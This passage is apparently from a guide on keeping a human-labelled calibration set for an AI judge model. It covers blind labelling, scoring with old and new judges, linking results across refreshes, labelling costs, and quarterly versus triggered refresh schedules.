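2. **Label blind.** Mix the new outputs with about 30 old items. Ask graders to label them under the current guidelines, without showing them the old labels or which items are new.
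3. **Score.** Run the current judge on all 240 old items and the 60 new ones. If the judge is about to change, run both the old and new versions with the same settings.
4. **Link.** Calculate the change on the old items, using their original labels, and check it separately for each batch and type of request.
5. **Retire.** Move the oldest 60 items to the tuning set or the archive, and record when and why they left.

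Labelling comes before scoring so that nobody can adjust a label after seeing the judge's verdict. The old judge scores the new items too, because if both the old and new judges score lower on them than on the old items, the new items are probably harder. Retirement comes last because an item is no longer safe for linking once the people tuning the judge have seen it.

If most of the changed labels among the 30 old items go in the same direction, the human standard may have changed. The team should then relabel more of the old items and compare the judge with both sets of labels. If the judge agrees with 85% of the old labels and 79% of the new ones on the same items, the record should show a 6-point break from the new standard. Replacing the old labels without marking the break would make it look as if the judge had gotten worse.

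With three graders and five minutes per label, the 90 items take 22.5 hours a quarter. Labelling 240 new items would take 60 hours. Items with more material take longer. The 32 conversations that Züfle and colleagues chose average 33 minutes each, so listening to them once would take one grader almost 18 hours.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Regular refreshes make labelling costs predictable and prevent the team from choosing a convenient moment to replace items. But a fixed schedule can be too slow. If a company launches a product a week after a quarterly refresh, the calibration set will contain no examples involving that product for almost three months.

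Refreshing more often also increases the standard error, because each refresh adds another link. Replacing 20 items a month requires the same number of labels as replacing 60 a quarter. But if correctness changes on 10% of the common items at each refresh, the standard error after a year is 7.4 points for monthly refreshes and 4.7 for quarterly ones. Moses notes the same problem in testing programmes that introduce many new versions and link each one using a small group of people.

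A quarterly refresh with a short list of exceptions is a reasonable compromise. A new product, a new grading policy or a known leak justifies an early refresh. If a provider announces it will withdraw the judge model, the team should move the next refresh forward so it can score the items with both the old judge and its replacement.

A low score alone is a reason to investigate, but not to replace the items. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of current work, but by chance agrees on only 70% of a new batch of 60 items. If the team discards the batch and draws another, the next result will probably be closer to 80%, and the team may wrongly conclude that the first batch was faulty. If it always discards low-scoring batches but keeps high-scoring ones, its record will gradually overstate how well the judge works.
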